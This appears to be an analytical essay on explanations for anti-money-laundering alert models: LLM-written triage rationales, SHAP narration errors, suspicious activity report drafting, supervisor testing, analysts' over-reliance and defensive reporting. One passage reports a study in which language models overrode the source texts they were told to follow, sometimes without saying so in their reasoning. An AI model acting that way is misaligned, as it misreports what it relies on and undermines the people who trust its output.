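Most of the improvement in citations comes from giving the model a fixed set of documents to cite. Detection also improved, with the full system scoring 0.62 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.51 for boosted trees and 0.41 for the language model alone. All of these results come from synthetic data, with policy documents and case summaries that the researchers produced themselves. Real customer files are longer and messier, and often contain contradictions.

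With 0.88 of sentences supported, only about 28 per cent of ten-sentence rationales would have support for every sentence if errors were independent (0.88 to the tenth power). Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the true share may be higher. A sentence also counts as supported if the cited item contains its names and figures, even when the sentence draws the wrong conclusion from them.

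The faithfulness score of 0.76 is harder to interpret. The researchers removed an important cited item and checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its rationale or decision in the expected direction. A failure could mean that the model had not relied on the item or that the remaining evidence was enough, and the score does not distinguish between the two. For example, if a customer made ten cash deposits just under the reporting threshold and the test removes one, a good model should still escalate the case.

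The 76 per cent that passed may not all be faithful either. The checking program already rejects citations of missing items, so the model has to stop citing a removed item whether or not that item had influenced its decision. As a control, the researchers could remove items the rationale had not cited and see how often the decision changed anyway.

That control would also address the most serious gap, which is that the test examines only the evidence the model cited. For the woman with the foreign phone code, a rationale that cited only her cash deposits would pass, because her score would fall below the threshold without them. Her score would also fall below the threshold if her phone number were domestic, but a test of the cited evidence would not reveal that.

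The flip conditions have a different weakness, because the system relies partly on a separate validator to accept them. The validator can be a set of rules or a small scoring model. If it and the language model give weight to different facts, the statement "without the wire, this alert would not need escalation" may describe how the validator works rather than how the language model does.

### Putting SHAP values into words

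OCBC's language model puts ten SHAP values into words and makes no decisions. The prompt gives each SHAP value along with the feature's meaning, the feature's value and how that compares with other cases, so the bank knows exactly what the text should match.

The generated text is not always accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested three models for factual accuracy. The one OCBC chose scored 4.20 out of 5, and the other two scored 3.65 and 2.55. The evaluators did not know which model had written each text. Common errors included exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money in to money out. OCBC uses prompt instructions and periodic human review to limit the remaining errors.

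A short program could prevent much of this by comparing every number in the text with the ten input SHAP values, much as the triage system checks amounts against the file. It would catch tenfold errors before they reached an analyst.

Errors of meaning are harder to catch. In one of the two sample texts that Zhang and colleagues published, the language model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggested that someone may be using established accounts for illicit purposes. The feature with the largest average effect in OCBC's model is the number of days since the customer's birth. The language model probably described a 32-year-old customer as a 32-year-old entity and based its suspicion on that mistake. Because the number is right, a program that checked only numbers would miss the error.

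The other sample lists a "relatively low total transaction value" among the signs of mule activity. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that lower transaction activity generally reduced SHAP values, which in their chart means lower risk. If that was also true of this customer, the text counted a sign of lower risk against her. The prompt makes this mistake more likely because it contains a request for "suspicious patterns or red flags" but none for evidence of lower risk. Analysts confirmed both customers as mules, so neither error changed the outcome, but the same sentences about an innocent customer would have pushed the analyst towards the wrong conclusion.

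Even an accurate narration is limited by the attributions it describes. For the customer who scored 0.80, the sentence "The cash deposits contributed most to the score" reports the SHAP values correctly. "The alert was due to the cash deposits" claims more than the values support, because they don't show what would have happened without the deposits. The wording is so similar that a language model instructed to keep things simple can easily write the second sentence when only the first is justified.

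### Drafting the report

A SAR has to be true of the customer, not of a model. The triage study left SAR drafting for later work, but its method of checking each claim against an identified record suits it well. A draft about the woman with the phone code might contain these claims:

| Claim in the draft | How the bank can check it |
|---|---|
| She made four cash deposits totalling $38,300 in two weeks | A program compares the amounts and dates with the account |
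| This is out of line with her declared income | The customer file gives the income, and an investigator judges the gap |
| She split the cash to avoid the reporting threshold | An investigator decides whether the facts support the inference |
| The bank knows of no reasonable explanation | Someone confirms that the bank looked for one |

A program can fully verify only the first of these. The last is the most dangerous to leave to a language model, because it is a standard phrase in such reports and the model is likely to write it whether or not anyone examined the facts. The draft could then record an examination that never took place.

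Claim-by-claim checks also miss omissions. Suppose the woman told the bank that the cash came from selling a car. The investigator may not believe her, but the FIU should know what she said. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that language models required to stay true to a source text sometimes overrode it. On one set of sources, 65.1 per cent of the reasoning traces from a Claude Sonnet model were classified as cases where the model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in its output. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three.

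GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. But the error is easy to make in a SAR, which has to repeat a customer's story accurately even though the story may well be false. Every sentence in a draft that left out the car sale could be correct, so a second person or program has to start from the file and look for what is missing from the draft. The triage system's separate list of contradicting evidence helps, provided that the investigator also compares it with the file.

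If the bank does all this, the draft can be as useful to the FIU as one that a person wrote, whatever raised the alert. The investigator still has to hold the suspicion that the report expresses. In *Shah*, the officer could explain in court which of the written grounds were his, but an investigator who approved a fluent draft in thirty seconds might find that difficult.

### What a supervisor can test

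Accuracy about a customer's account does not help the supervisor in the same way. A thousand rationales could contain only verified facts and still all omit the phone code that led the model to flag those customers. They would show that the bank's reports rest on real transactions, but not how the model chooses among customers with similar transactions.

If a language model makes the triage decisions, the bank can test it much as it would test a tree ensemble. It can change only the phone code in thousands of files and count how many recommendations change. It should also run unchanged files several times, because a language model can give different answers to identical questions, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked about the salt flat. Otherwise, the bank could mistake random variation for an effect of the phone code. A single run might also produce a rationale for a recommendation that the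 next run would reverse.

The rationales can be part of the bank's evidence if it tests how well they predict the model's behavior. The bank could give reviewers a sample of rationales and ask them to predict what the model would recommend for similar customers, as Mayne and colleagues did with language models as the readers. A high success rate would show that the rationales convey something real about how the model decides, and the failures would show where they mislead. US model risk guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not call for such a test, but the results would be better evidence for an examiner than a sample of well-written rationales.

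A model's rationales may mention seven in ten of the influences on its decisions and still omit the one that mattered in a particular customer's case. If that customer has a right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the bank would have to test the rationale on her own file before sending it, by changing the facts the rationale names, and some it does not, and running the model again.

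## Explanations from a party with a stake in the outcome

A bank that tests an explanation against a customer's file may find that the dialling code of her phone number pushed her score over the threshold. An honest explanation would then help her sue the bank for discrimination, so the bank has a reason not to write one. Bordt and colleagues argue that such conflicts of interest make post-hoc explanations unsuitable for most of the legal purposes they are meant to serve.

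### The argument from conflicting interests

They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company building a tool to detect skin cancer and the doctors who will use it both want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused someone a loan would rather give an explanation that nobody can challenge. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The law mostly demands explanations where the provider and the receiver have opposing interests.
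2. The provider chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and any baseline.
3. Different choices give different explanations of the same decision, and no objective standard makes one of them the correct one.
4. The receiver therefore cannot show that the provider picked the wrong explanation.
5. People need true explanations to trust a system, contest a decision or do better next time, so post-hoc explanations cannot serve these aims in adversarial settings.

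The paper's demonstrations mainly support the claim that the provider's choices matter. In one, a boosted tree model used 12 features to make a prediction about one person's income, and four standard methods explained that prediction. SHAP attributed a large share of it to age, while a counterfactual method ranked capital gains highest. In another, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP values differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. The models were 71 and 74 per cent accurate, so a developer could defend using either, and that choice also determines the explanation.

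Using breast cancer data, the team trained one linear model on the real diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent, yet their SHAP charts were hard to tell apart. An examiner who only checks whether the chart looks sensible could approve a model that has learned nothing.

Each of these charts concerns one person, picked from the first few in a test set, so they show how far explanations can diverge but not how often they do. However, the data sets have at most 30 features, and a bank's model with 280 leaves more room to choose among explanations. Other researchers have shown that a provider can go further and produce explanations that hide an input that affects the decision.

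I think the argument is weakest where it moves from "no single correct explanation" to "no way to show that an explanation is wrong". Anyone who can run the model can check that, for the customer who scored 0.80, "without the wire you would have scored 0.30" is true and "without the new account there would have been no alert" is false. The bank can still safely choose whichever true explanation suits it, for example by telling the woman with the foreign phone code only about her cash deposits.

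*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided three years after the paper, only partly addresses this. It rules out false explanations, but if a counterfactual explanation is enough, the company can still choose which of many to give.

### Where the interests really conflict

The paper's main example is a loan applicant. In anti-money-laundering monitoring, a bank deals with several parties, and its interests conflict with some of theirs much more than with others.

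A bank under examination wants to look compliant, and sometimes that has meant deceiving the examiner. According to the Justice Department, from 2009 to 2014 U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring system produced, based the caps on staffing rather than risk, and deliberately concealed this from the OCC. In its complaint, the department attributed the concealment to the bank's chief compliance officer at the time and said the bank failed to investigate and report substantial numbers of suspicious transactions. The prosecutor, Geoffrey Berman, said the purpose was "to create the appearance that the program was operating properly", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators fine U.S. Bank more than $600M for AML errors*.

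The bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. The Federal Reserve (2018) also told it to adopt procedures for giving examiners adequate and complete answers.

U.S. Bank could have attached a perfectly faithful explanation to every alert without revealing the problem, because the problem was the alerts that the caps suppressed. FinCEN (2018) cites tests of the caps' effects. An examiner who reads only explanations of alerts sees only the cases the bank chose to show, so better explanations would hardly help.

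The interests of a bank and its supervisor conflict only partly, though. Bordt and colleagues accept that the provider of an explanation has a reason to tell the truth if it expects to deal with the receiver for a long time and the receiver can test the explanation. A supervisor deals with the same bank for years and can punish it for lying. Whether this is enough to keep the bank honest depends on how often the supervisor tests the bank's explanations.

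A bank's interests conflict much less with those of the FIU. Both want reports that help investigations, and a bank gains nothing from sending an investigator to the wrong account. The FIU can also check many of the facts in a report against what other banks have sent it. Their interests diverge when the bank reports a suspicion late. If the bank closed an alert on the same customer a year ago, it has a reason to present its suspicion as new, and an explanation logged with the old alert could contradict that claim. What the bank knew and when it knew it concerns the supervisor at least as much as the FIU.

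The customer is in the position the paper describes, and in some ways is worse off. She usually deals with the bank over a closed account only once, so the bank has little future trust to lose. She cannot run the model, and the ban on tipping off may force an honest bank to give her a vague answer that looks the same as one from a bank hiding discrimination.

Customers might try to check explanations by pooling them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region of similar customers in which the rule is supposed to match the model. An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations can test the rule only on other customers in that region. If the smallest region holds a share λ of all customers, the auditor needs a number of customers roughly proportional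 to 1/λ. For some models and explanations, any auditor with much less data misjudges the explanations' accuracy at least a third of the time.

The region an explanation describes can be tiny. In one artificial example with d inputs, a linear explanation for certain points either misdescribes at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a 3^(1−d) share of the data. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one customer in a billion. The problem may be less severe in real data, and the result does not cover SHAP, because nobody can say exactly which region a Shapley value describes. Bank customers could hardly begin such an audit anyway, since most never learn that they had an alert.

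A vendor selling a monitoring model wants to protect its trade secrets and make the sale, while the bank wants to know where the model fails. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The United Arab Emirates' central bank considers a model not fit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

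Once the bank has bought the model, it has to defend the purchase to its supervisor. This brings its interests closer to the vendor's, and it may be willing to pass on the vendor's explanations without examining them closely.

### Taking the choice away from the bank

An authority could prescribe the method, settings and baseline before anyone computes an explanation, so that the bank cannot try several combinations and keep the most flattering result. This would make the explanation somewhat more reliable, but the bank would still choose the model, and the diabetes example shows how much difference that choice can make. The authority also has to choose well. If it required every bank to compare customers with others from the same country, SHAP would attribute nothing to the phone code at any bank in its jurisdiction.

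It would also have to know that banks followed the rule. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, wrote a direct technical reply to Bordt and colleagues on this point. It has two parts:

- **Commitment:** the bank publishes a cryptographic code that fixes the model's weights, and can fix the explainer's settings, without revealing the weights. It works like a sealed envelope.
- **Proof:** with each LIME explanation, the bank sends a small file proving that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The recipient can check the file but learns nothing more about the model from it.

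LIME generates its altered copies at random, so a bank could repeat the draw until it liked the result. The protocol prevents this by making the draw depend on two random numbers, one from the bank and one from the recipient.

With standard LIME, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, OCBC could prove its explanations for a month's 302 alerts in under eight hours. However, the tested models were very small (neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and forests of five or six trees), so proofs for a real monitoring model would probably take much longer.

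A valid proof shows that the bank computed the LIME explanation correctly, but the explanation may still describe the model poorly. The system prevents some kinds of cheating, but Yadav and colleagues note that it cannot protect against a provider who corrupts the model itself.

I expect the method to be most useful between vendors and banks. A bank often has to accept a vendor's refusal to disclose its model's weights, but it could ask for proofs as a condition of the contract. The method would be less useful to a supervisor, who can demand to see the model, or to a customer, who may not be allowed to know about the alert.

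### Giving the supervisor its own tools

A supervisor that can run cases through the model could also compute its own explanations. The BIS Innovation Hub is building a prototype for this in *Project Noor* (2025), with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. The prototype combines explanation methods with risk analytics so that supervisors can independently examine a bank's model, assess its fairness and test its robustness. Banks remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project will not set standards for how they do it.

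The project's own examples are credit decisions and fraud alerts, but the Financial Conduct Authority also leads on tackling money laundering in Britain, so it would be natural to try the tools on anti-money-laundering monitoring models. The partners planned to consult the banking industry over 12 months, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*. The project began in August 2025 and is still listed as ongoing. It has published no results so far, so it is unknown whether the tools would find a fault that a bank's own explanations had missed.

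If they work, the party with something to hide will no longer choose the method and baseline. That would be a real gain, even though a supervisor's SHAP values have the same technical limits as a bank's.

A supervisor could go further and obtain the source code and training data. It could then check whether the bank computed its explanations properly, and retrain the model with other settings to see what changes. Bordt and colleagues doubt that this would settle which explanation is right, and point out that it takes a lot of staff and money. I think they underrate one use of the data, which is to show where a fault came from. In the phone-code case, past reports would reveal the analysts' bias, which the bank has to know about to fix the model.

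### Testing the model instead

Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can query the model ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions. In the phone-code case, she could change the code across a thousand files herself. For a cap like U.S. Bank's, she would sample customers who had no alert and have someone investigate them. Neither test depends on anything the bank has written about its model.

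She does have to make sure she is testing the model the bank really uses. One check is to rerun a sample of old cases and compare the results with the scores in the bank's log.

For the supervisor, this kind of testing can largely replace explanations of single alerts. The supervisor needs to know how the system behaves, and testing a thousand changed files gives better evidence of that than reading as many charts. But the paper's claim that "the explanations are useless" goes too far. A model with 280 inputs has 39,060 pairs of inputs, and an examiner cannot test every pair in every kind of case. A large attribution for the phone code, whoever computed it, would show her where to start, so a bank's explanation can be worth reading for anything in it that counts against the bank.

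The paper accepts that an examiner's tests may resemble some explanation methods, but argues mainly that the examiner should design and run them. On that reading, little disagreement remains. An attribution that the supervisor computes to decide what to test is part of the supervisor's investigation, not the bank's defence.

Some authorities are moving in this direction. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, looks more closely at explainability, including how an application behaves under different conditions, where a firm must justify decisions to clients or to FINMA. They also suggest that supervisors could accept a high-performing model that falls somewhat short on explainability if the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, some of them by third parties. In the United States, the OCC's November framework lists testing and independent challenge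 among the ways to show that controls work, though Morrison Foerster notes that how independent the tests should be may depend on how material the use is. Since the framework is not binding, an American bank may still be the only party that tests its model.

Testing cannot replace the explanation owed to a customer under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because a regulator's finding that the model is fair on average does not explain the decision in her case. The bank will usually write that explanation. A data protection authority that checks it should change some inputs the bank did not name, starting with the phone code, to see whether the bank gave a true but convenient reason and left out others that affected the decision.

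## Whether explanations help the analyst who decides

Few explanations of alerts reach an authority or a customer. The usual reader is the bank analyst who decides what to do about the alert. The law relies on her because the suspicion in a report has to be a person's, and because her review keeps a decision such as closing an account from counting as fully automated. An explanation strengthens her review if it helps her catch the model's errors, and weakens it if it only makes her more likely to agree with the model.

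### When a review counts

The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines calling for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) explains that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider more than the automated result.

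The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests asking whether reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks, and whether they can correct or disregard its data. One example the authority gives is a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, which a person would recognise as a typing error. In a laundering alert, the algorithm might lack the information that the customer has just sold a house. An analyst who sees only a score and ten SHAP values has almost no basis for disagreeing with the model.

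The *SCHUFA* case (CJEU, *OQ v Land Hessen*, C-634/21, 2023) shows how heavily lenders can rely on a score. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA would not tell her which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, and said that its clients made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

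The CJEU therefore treated the score itself as the automated decision. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This reasoning fits a bank that buys laundering scores from a vendor better than one that computes its own, since the second bank both produces the score and makes the decision. A customer of the second bank could argue more simply that the analyst's review was a formality. Both arguments depend on how people use the score. A Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary on *SCHUFA* makes the same point, that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders.

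In a 2023 case about Uber drivers, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków investigated every signal of possible fraud by hand. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), the court held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. A bank in Uber's position would want records of how often its analysts had overruled the model, and why.

British law uses a similar test. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator. In May the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply this test inconsistently.

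### Agreement and over-reliance

A high rate of agreement with the model does not prove that the analyst's review is a formality, because the model may usually be right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance as the share of its right outputs that a person rejects.

Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, of which 89 deserve a case and 11 do not. These invented figures show how an explanation could change an analyst's review:

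| Analyst | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts rejected | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 89 of 89 | 0 of 11 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Reviews without explanations | 85 of 89 | 6 of 11 | 90% | 91% | 45% |
| Reviews with explanations | 88 of 89 | 3 of 11 | 96% | 91% | 73% |

The explanations leave the analyst's accuracy unchanged. She now misses one suspicious customer instead of four, which the bank and the FIU would welcome. But she wrongly judges eight customers suspicious instead of five, so her review is a weaker safeguard for customers who did nothing suspicious.

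### Two experiments with fraud analysts

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare decisions made with it to decisions made from the same data and score without it. If they compare an explained model with no model, they cannot tell whether the score or the explanation made the difference.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment with the right comparison. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer, all of them hard for the retailer's model to classify and half of them fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 payments with the data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and 300 with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models. Each explanation listed six inputs.

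With the data alone, the analysts were right 62 per cent of the time and took about 60 seconds per payment. Adding the score cut the time to 45 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51 per cent, about chance level. With explanations, accuracy was between 57 and 60 per cent and the time between 43 and 50 seconds. The explanations may therefore have restored some of the accuracy lost when the score was added, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

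In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and the analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Two of these conditions used sham explanations, which listed random inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a timestamp.

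Accuracy was a poor measure because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers instead estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51 s |
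| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 58 s |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 29.9% | 62 s |

The real explanations did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone, and they made the analysts slower and more confident. The analysts were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and of 27 to 36 per cent with explanations. They recognised that the sham explanations were poor and reported less confidence when given them, but their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

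The drop in fraud caught was not statistically significant, but with only about 75 frauds in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of ten points. The drop was similar with sham explanations, which suggests that the content of the explanations did not cause it. The explanation conditions also came last, so fatigue or familiarity may have contributed.

Even the time saved by the score is less of a benefit than it seems. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted 600 seconds for each escalation, in which a reviewer asks a senior colleague about a doubtful case. The score cut escalations from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent of payments, which would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. Careful reviewers escalate doubtful cases, so much of the extra speed came from less review.

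Three analysts are too few to settle whether explanations help. They also spent only about a minute on each payment, while a laundering investigation can take hours and draws on much more than the model's inputs.

### What laundering analysts report

There appears to be no comparable experiment with anti-money-laundering analysts. The available studies mostly report analysts' opinions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that trace a path between accounts than to lists of features. The study did not measure whether the explanations improved their decisions, and the fraud analysts' confidence is a reason not to assume that they did.

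At OCBC, three full-time analysts used the model and its written explanations for a month. Zhang and colleagues report that the analysts found the alerts easier to triage and noticed warning signs they did not normally monitor. This feedback is useful, but no group worked with the same alerts without the explanations. The higher share of confirmed alerts does not make up for this missing comparison, because the same analysts confirmed the alerts.

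Claims about productivity need the same caution. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) states that one analyst could do the work of six, but that figure comes from the amount of context supplied with each alert, not from timing analysts at work.

Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, give the best account of how a score affects investigators. They spent two years with a European bank and interviewed staff 23 times. The bank's model scored alerts that rules had already raised, and in one version investigators could see whether it rated each alert high, medium or low risk. One investigator said this "influences me quite a bit". Another thought it might help some colleagues but could also bias them. The researchers warn that investigators may put little effort into alerts with low scores.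 Interviews cannot show how many decisions the ratings changed.

### Prose from language models

Language models can write a more persuasive explanation than a list of six inputs. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested several styles of prose explanation on about 320 people who made predictions from census or student data. People followed the AI slightly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw its prediction alone, and the most persuasive style did not increase their reliance further. No style made their predictions more accurate.

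*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had about 27 people answer hard questions in three stages. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also reading its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *From Text to Trust* found that adding a language model's analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

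None of these experiments used bank analysts, so they show only what might happen with laundering alerts. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), which is closer to the subject, describes a software agent that could overrule a fraud classifier and write out its reasons. The reasons were coherent, but they created misplaced confidence and did not show that the agent's judgement was better. A bank that uses such an agent should separately measure how much analysts rely on the written reasons and how much they rely on the score.

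### Evidence that explanations can help

Automation bias means following a tool's advice even when available information shows that it is wrong. Many experiments on it use paid volunteers who have no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. When experts did work that matched their own jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent, which is a good reason not to apply the results from volunteers directly to a trained investigator who may have to defend her decision.

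Some experiments have also found large improvements. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), 14 analysts at two Chinese securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerated their use of AI. Those who received evidence reports about particular claims detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1 per cent faster, with no significant rise in false positives. However, the other group had only its standard tools, so the improvement may come from the detection system rather than its explanations.

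*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested software that directs people to the relevant features of computer security alerts. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 per cent, and the average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds. On false alarms, which matter most to an innocent bank customer, 7 of 13 participants answered correctly with this guidance and none without it. Another version, which gave guidance repeatedly, did not improve accuracy and saved almost no time, but participants always used it last, so the order may have affected the result.

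Both successful tools pointed people to something they could check, either a company's claim or a feature of an alert. A counterfactual that lists payments might help a money-laundering investigator in the same way.

Automating drafting may save more time than automating triage. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) reports that investigators often spend several hours writing the narrative of one suspicious activity report. Even an automated draft that took an hour to check could free time for investigation, though the bank might not use it that way.

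### Designs that could protect the review

One option is to ask the analyst for a judgement before she sees the score. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this order with medical experts, who assessed pathology images and then received AI advice. In 560 assessments, the experts reversed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 errors but abandoning 38 right answers. Time pressure did not make reversals from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

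Asking analysts for their own decision before showing them the model's recommendation does not stop them from deferring to it, but it does leave a record of every change of mind. The bank could use that record to find out whether the model's advice does more good than harm. The record would also be much better evidence of a real review than a signature under the model's recommendation.

An analyst can never be entirely independent of the model, because she knows from the alert that something looked suspicious. The bank could make an alert less of a hint by mixing some customers without alerts into her queue. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest hiding the score from investigators or giving them a fuller explanation in context. The bank's planners wanted to keep the score because they used it to decide which alerts to handle first, but they could use it that way without showing it to the investigator.

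The bank could also show evidence against the alert as prominently as evidence for it. OCBC prompts its language model only for suspicious patterns, so the analyst has to think of innocent explanations herself. A list of missing facts, such as an unknown source of income, would give her something to look for. This idea is sensible but still needs testing with anti-money-laundering analysts. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust in the AI is low, because such explanations can lead a user who already trusts it to rely on it too much.

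The effort each choice takes also affects what the analyst decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's suggestion when doing so took extra work. In a bank, agreeing with an alert has traditionally taken more work than dismissing it, because agreeing leads to a case and perhaps hours of writing. If a language model drafts the report immediately, agreeing becomes easier, and dismissing the alert may become the choice that needs written justification.

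Training may reduce blind acceptance. In *ComplianceNLP* (2026), which describes a system that compares a bank's policies with regulations, 34 per cent of analysts at first accepted its output without checking it. The figure fell to 12 per cent after the bank introduced weekly calibration exercises and displayed confidence scores. There was no comparison group, so some of the analysts may have learned from experience. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human overseers aware of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not explain how. Ordinary laundering monitoring probably does not count as high-risk under the Act.

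A bank could test how its explanations affect analysts' decisions by removing them from a random half of its alerts. Other investigators, who saw neither the score nor the explanation, would then thoroughly review every case, including those the analysts had dismissed. To detect a fall in the share of wrong alerts that analysts catch from 6 in 11 to 3 in 11, the bank would need about 50 wrong alerts in each half. If 11 per cent of OCBC's 302 monthly alerts are wrong, collecting that many would take about three months.

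## Defensive reporting

An analyst may also report a customer when neither the score nor the explanation has convinced her. Regulators may fine her bank if she closes an alert on a customer who turns out to be a launderer, but the bank usually pays nothing if she reports someone innocent. This imbalance encourages defensive reporting, which means filing reports to avoid blame.

A report is defensive if the bank files it only because it could be blamed for closing the alert. A report made out of caution is not necessarily defensive, because the legal bar for suspicion is low and an analyst who reports a 2 per cent chance of laundering may only be doing what the law requires. Nor is a report defensive if it results from an honest error, as when an analyst mistakes a restaurant's daily takings for structured deposits and sincerely suspects the owner.

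An outsider can't easily tell whether a report is defensive, because all three kinds of report contain much the same narrative. Learning later whether the person named was laundering money doesn't settle it either, since both defensive and well-founded reports can name launderers or innocent people.

### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of how governments enforce money-laundering law through banks. It has one bank, one government and one transaction, and it rests on these assumptions:

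- The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. It then gets a signal, suspicious or innocent, which is right with a fixed probability. It is never certain.
- Filing a report costs the bank something as well.
- The government sees whether the bank reported, but not which signal the bank got, and nobody can reconstruct that signal later.
- The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. It fines the bank only if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report. Reporting an innocent customer carries no fine.

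For example, a hypothetical bank has 10,000 alerts, 100 of which concern launderers, and its review is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Result of the review | Launderers | Innocent customers | Chance of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Looks innocent | 5 | 9,405 | 0.053% |

Filing a report costs the bank $1,000. Missing a launderer costs it $1,000,000 on average, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government finds out. The bank therefore saves money by filing whenever the chance of laundering is above 0.1 per cent (1,000 / 1,000,000). It files on the 590 customers who look suspicious, and about one report in six is about a launderer.

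If the expected penalty doubles, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent, and even the customers who look innocent are above it. The bank then files 10,000 reports, of which one in a hundred is about a launderer. The authorities learn no more from these reports than they would from the unreviewed list of alerts.

Takáts finds three outcomes as fines rise. With very low fines, the bank doesn't monitor. With moderate fines, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. With excessive fines, it reports everything, and prosecutions fall back to the level they would have had with no fines, because reports on everybody give the government no more information than it would have without any reports. Society is then worse off than without fines, since it has paid for the monitoring and filing. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions an "information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates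 tax rates to tax revenue.

Some of the other results are surprising. Fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder anyway and the bank's risk of being caught rises without any change in the fine. Filing can also be too cheap. A fine that produces the moderate outcome exists only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of monitoring, c the cost of filing, α the share of launderers and δ the accuracy of the signal. In the example, monitoring can cost up to about $17,800 an alert when filing costs $1,000, but only about $178 when filing costs $10. Takáts accordingly suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

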